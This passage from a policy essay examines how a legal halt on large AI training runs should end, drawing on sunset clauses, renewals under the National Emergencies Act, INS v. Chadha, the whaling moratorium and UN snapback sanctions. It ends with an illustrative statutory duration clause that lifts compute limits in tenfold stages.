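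Congress made the first mistake with its 1994 ban on the sale of many new semi-automatic rifles, which was set to last ten years. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52–47 to extend the ban, but only as an amendment to another gun bill, which then failed. The House never voted on an extension, and the ban lapsed that September, although President George W. Bush had said he would sign one.

### Emergencies that presidents keep renewing

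The National Emergencies Act has the opposite problem, because it lets a president renew an emergency every year without a vote or new evidence. Congress passed the Act in 1976 partly because presidents had left four emergencies in force, the oldest from the banking crisis of 1933. Under the Act, an emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president, in the 90 days before, publishes a notice that it will continue and sends the notice to Congress.

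The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, counted 51 emergencies in force on 5 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). The oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. President Trump extended it into a 48th year in the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026), saying that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and that the two countries are still carrying out the January 1981 agreements that freed the hostages. Zhang (2026) reports in *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* that in September Trump had also renewed the emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001, for the 25th consecutive year.

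The first 33 entries in the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* run from November 1979 to 14 September 2001. Nine of those emergencies were still in force in June 2026, and presidents had revoked 22. Only one, about Russian uranium, clearly ended because nobody renewed it, and by then a newer emergency protected the same property. Nobody appears ever to have renewed or terminated the remaining one, a second declaration about Iran from 1980. Annual expiry has therefore had little effect beyond requiring presidents to file renewal notices.

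The Brennan Center thinks the 1995 Iran emergency "technically lapsed" for two months in 2018, because President Obama had renewed it for one year in January 2017 and President Trump did not renew it again until March 2018. That is debatable, since the National Emergencies Act counts from the anniversary of the declaration, and both notices came within the 90 days before that date. The sanctions continued either way, but a developer under a halt order would sue over a gap like that. A halt statute should specify the date on which each period ends.

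### How *Chadha* gave the president a veto

Congress originally kept the power to end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which both houses pass and the president does not sign. It lost that power because of an immigration case. Jagdish Chadha had come to the United States as a student and overstayed his visa. An immigration judge let him stay, but a statute allowed either house of Congress to reverse such decisions, and in 1975 the House of Representatives reversed his.

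In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled for Chadha by seven votes to two. It held that the House was legislating when it changed his legal rights, and that the Constitution requires legislation to pass both houses and go to the president for signature or veto. The same reasoning applied to concurrent resolutions, so in 1985 Congress amended the National Emergencies Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

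In 2019 President Trump declared an emergency to pay for barriers on the Mexican border after Congress had refused him the money. The House voted 245–182 and the Senate 59–41 to end it. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. Congress has ended only one emergency by resolution, the one declared over the coronavirus. President Biden signed that resolution in April 2023, a month before he had planned to end the emergency.

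The Act also requires each house to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but Congress ignored this duty for decades. In March 2025, House leaders avoided a vote on some of the tariff emergencies by passing a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count as calendar days under the Act.

### What happens if nobody acts

Legislatures are often too divided or too busy to vote, so the default matters more than the formal power to decide.

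| Design | Example | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | The 1994 rifle ban | The restriction ends |
| Renewal by the executive | National Emergencies Act | The emergency ends, but one signature prevents this |
| Renewal by rising majorities | South Africa's constitution | The emergency ends, and each extension is harder to pass |
| Continuation until a vote to end it | The whaling moratorium | The restriction continues |
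| Snapback | UN sanctions on Iran | A lifted restriction returns after a complaint |

In 2004, Bruce Ackerman, a Yale law professor worried about mass detention after terrorist attacks, proposed requiring increasingly large majorities in Congress to extend an emergency. The president could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two months, 60% for another two, 70% for two more, and 80% for each two months after that. Under the milder rules in Section 37 of South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency lasts up to 21 days, a majority of the National Assembly can extend it for up to three months, and every later extension needs 60%.

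Ackerman's proposal protects a minority whose rights are at risk, but it would be a bad fit for a halt that might last decades. From about the seventh month, 21 senators could end the halt, and AI companies would know how many they had to persuade. Strict rules can also lead governments to use looser laws. During the coronavirus pandemic, South Africa's government never declared a state of emergency. For two years it in­stead used a disaster law that lets a minister extend the measures month by month without a vote.

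The whaling moratorium, by contrast, continues unless members vote to end it. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission set commercial catch limits at zero from 1986 and promised a review by 1990. Raising the limits takes three-quarters of the votes cast. Forty years later they are still zero, although Japan left in 2019 to resume commercial whaling. A halt with this default would probably outlast one that needed renewal, but frustrated governments might leave.

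Under a snapback clause, a restriction that has been lifted returns by default unless a vote keeps it off. In 2015 the UN Security Council lifted sanctions on Iran as part of a nuclear deal. If a participant in the deal reported "significant non-performance", the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them off. Any permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing that vote, so Russia could not use its veto to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany made such a report on 28 August 2025. Only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions off, and the sanctions returned a month after the report.

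The wording still left room for dispute. The United States tried to use the snapback mechanism in 2020, but most Council members replied that it had left the deal two years earlier and was no longer a participant. Russia and China rejected the 2025 snapback as legally void. A halt agreement should list who may report a breach and specify whether that includes states that have left the agreement.

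### Do sunset clauses end laws?

The evidence on whether sunset clauses end laws is mixed. The Defense Production Act's sunset clause has not ended it in 76 years, though it has caused several lapses. When Congress expanded surveillance powers in 2001, it set sixteen provisions to expire at the end of 2005, then made fourteen of them permanent. One of the other two, on business records, lapsed in 2020. In 1974, Britain's Parliament passed an anti-terrorism act that was due to expire after six months, then kept renewing or replacing it until a permanent law took over in 2001. The legal scholar Rebecca Kysar has argued that temporary tax laws tend to survive because each expiry date gives lobbyists and legislators a reason to deal with each other again.

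These laws mostly gave officials powers or gave companies money, so well-organised groups wanted them to continue. A training ban would be more like the rifle ban, in that an industry would gain from its expiry. The Miller Center's *Emergencies, Congress, and the Executive* recommends sunsets of four to five years for laws passed in a crisis, and suggests that a failure to renew would perhaps reflect disagreement about whether the crisis continues. The rifle ban is a counterexample, because it lapsed even though the president and a majority of the Senate favoured keeping it.

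### Proposals to shorten American emergencies

Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University, argues in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026) that presidents have often tried to turn emergency powers into unlimited authority. The abstract of a chapter he wrote with Joshua Braver, posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026), calls for both new legislation and judges who defer less to the president. The Brennan Center and the Cato Institute have also proposed limits.

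| Proposal | Limit on a new emergency without Congress | Limit on IEEPA measures without Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Somin and Braver | 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress is in session | 30 or 60 days (Somin) |
| Brennan Center | 30 days | No separate limit |
| Cato Institute, 2022 | 20 days, then renewal by vote each year | 90 days, then renewal by vote each year |

A bipartisan Senate bill of 2023 would have required Congress to approve emergencies, but it lapsed when that Congress ended.

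Any of these limits would remove IEEPA's main attraction for a halt, which is that a president can keep using it for years. A halt based on IEEPA would need a congressional vote within three months at most. That limit seems worth accepting, since a president who can stop an industry indefinitely by signing a notice each year is dangerous whatever his reasons. A dormant halt statute raises less of this concern because Congress has already voted for the ban. But the unusual powers that officials use to enforce it, such as cutting off a data centre's electricity, should expire quickly.

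### Ending the halt when the agreement fails or succeeds

The halt could end because a party withdraws, because a party breaks the agreement, or because experts conclude that training has become safe enough, and each case needs its own rule.

The American nuclear test ban of 1992 lifted after a test by a country that was not a main rival. A halt statute should therefore name the states whose withdrawal would end the ban, which at first means China. MIRI's draft treaty requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal, so the ban should continue until the notice runs out. The statute should also survive an American withdrawal, because if the ban ended with the treaty, a president could probably end both alone. President Carter gave notice to end a defence treaty with Taiwan without asking Congress, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit by members of Congress without deciding whether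 he could.

A breach should not end the halt automatically either. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of violating a treaty on medium-range missiles but did not suspend its own obligations until February 2019. The delay gave diplomats time to seek compliance, though it also gave Russia time to deploy the disputed missile. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, only a "material" breach can justify suspending or ending a treaty. A statute could likewise allow the halt to be suspended or ended only over training runs many times the limit, and not over small violations such as a university slightly exceeding it.

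A safety finding is the hardest basis for termination to draft, because nobody can fully test a large model before training it. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that capability tests can miss dangers. Missed dangers matter more when the tests would end a pause than when they would start one. A good result should allow a somewhat larger training run under supervision, rather than remove every limit.

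### Why training should resume in stages

Suppose that during a two-year halt the number of AI chips doubles each year, as companies buy them to run existing models, and training methods become three times as efficient each year, the slow end of the range that Barnett cites. A developer could then have four times as many chips and get nine times as much from each operation, so it could match the running example's six weeks of training in about 28 hours. The treaty's research restrictions should make this speedup smaller, but every laboratory would still expect its rivals to start training within minutes of the deadline.

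A known end date also weakens the halt before that date arrives. A government that expects everyone to resume on 1 January loses little if others catch it cheating on 31 December. Its rivals can work this out too, which gives them a reason to cheat earlier.

England's exit from its last coronavirus lockdown in 2021 is a useful model for lifting a halt in stages. Ministers planned four steps at least five weeks apart, which allowed four weeks to see the effect of each step and a week's notice of the next. They delayed the final step by four weeks when a new variant spread. The Commerce Department also restored access to Anthropic's models in stages, though on a smaller scale.

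For AI, the compute threshold could rise tenfold at each stage. The cluster in the running example would need 28 hours to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, 12 days to reach 10²⁶ and 116 days to reach 10²⁷. Between stages, regulators would need time to test the new models, and other governments to check that nobody had exceeded the current threshold.

The statute must also deal with models that developers saved when the halt began. The developer in the example has one trained with 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the law counted only new computing, that developer could resume training the old model at the first stage and be far ahead of everyone else. Counting all the computing ever used on a model prevents this, because the developer must then start a smaller model or wait for the 10²⁷ stage.

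### An illustrative duration clause

These paragraphs continue the trigger clause, which ended at (f).

| Illustrative text | Note |
|---|---|
| **(g) Duration.** If the report required by paragraph (e) arrives on time, section 2 remains in force until Congress repeals it or the stages in paragraph (k) are complete. | Inaction keeps the ban in place, and a president can't end it by leaving the treaty. |
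| **(h) Special powers.** The powers to disconnect electricity and to search undeclared sites expire after 180 days. Congress may renew them for up to one year at a time. Inspection of declared sites continues as long as section 2 does. | The most intrusive powers need regular votes, but their expiry does not stop routine verification. |
| **(i) Vote.** By day 180, and every year after that, each house shall vote on whether to end section 2. | Each house controls its own procedure, so a court would not enforce this. It makes avoiding the vote more embarrassing. |
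| **(j) Withdrawal or breach.** Paragraph (k) applies when a withdrawal by China takes effect. It also applies 60 days after the technical body reports a Chinese training run above ten times the limit, unless the body reports that the run has stopped. If only the Secretary of State alleges a breach, Congress must approve. | The clause names the country, the size of the breach and who must find it. A president can't end the halt with a doubtful accusation. |
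| **(k) Stages.** When this paragraph applies, or the parties agree to resume, the limit rises tenfold. It rises tenfold again after each 90 days, up to 10²⁷ FLOP, if the regulator has published tests of the models from the previous stage. All computing ever used on a model counts. The stages are complete 90 days after the limit reaches 10²⁷. | From a limit of 10²⁴, the developer in the example could continue its old model no sooner than 180 days after the first increase. |
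| **(l) Snapback.** If the regulator or the technical body reports a serious incident or a hidden training run during the stages, the previous limit returns at once. It stays until both agree to raise it. | Either body can restore the limit, and neither can lift it alone. |

If the Chinese report had not arrived by day 30, the ban would end all at once. That is tolerable because chips and methods would have had only a month to improve.

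| Day | What should happen | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The notice arrives at 9 a.m. on Monday. The Secretary of State certifies it, and the developer has six hours to stop. | The notice takes effect at 9 p.m., and the developer must stop by 3 a.m. on Tuesday. |
| 7 | The developer has had its hearing on the facts, and inspectors have checked the American data centre. | The ban continues, and the developer can ask a court to order the hearing. |
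| 30 | The technical body has reported on the ten largest declared data centres in China. | The ban ends. |
| 180 | Officials have finished the chip inventory, due on day 120. Congress votes on the ban and on the special powers. | The special powers expire. The ban and routine inspections continue. |
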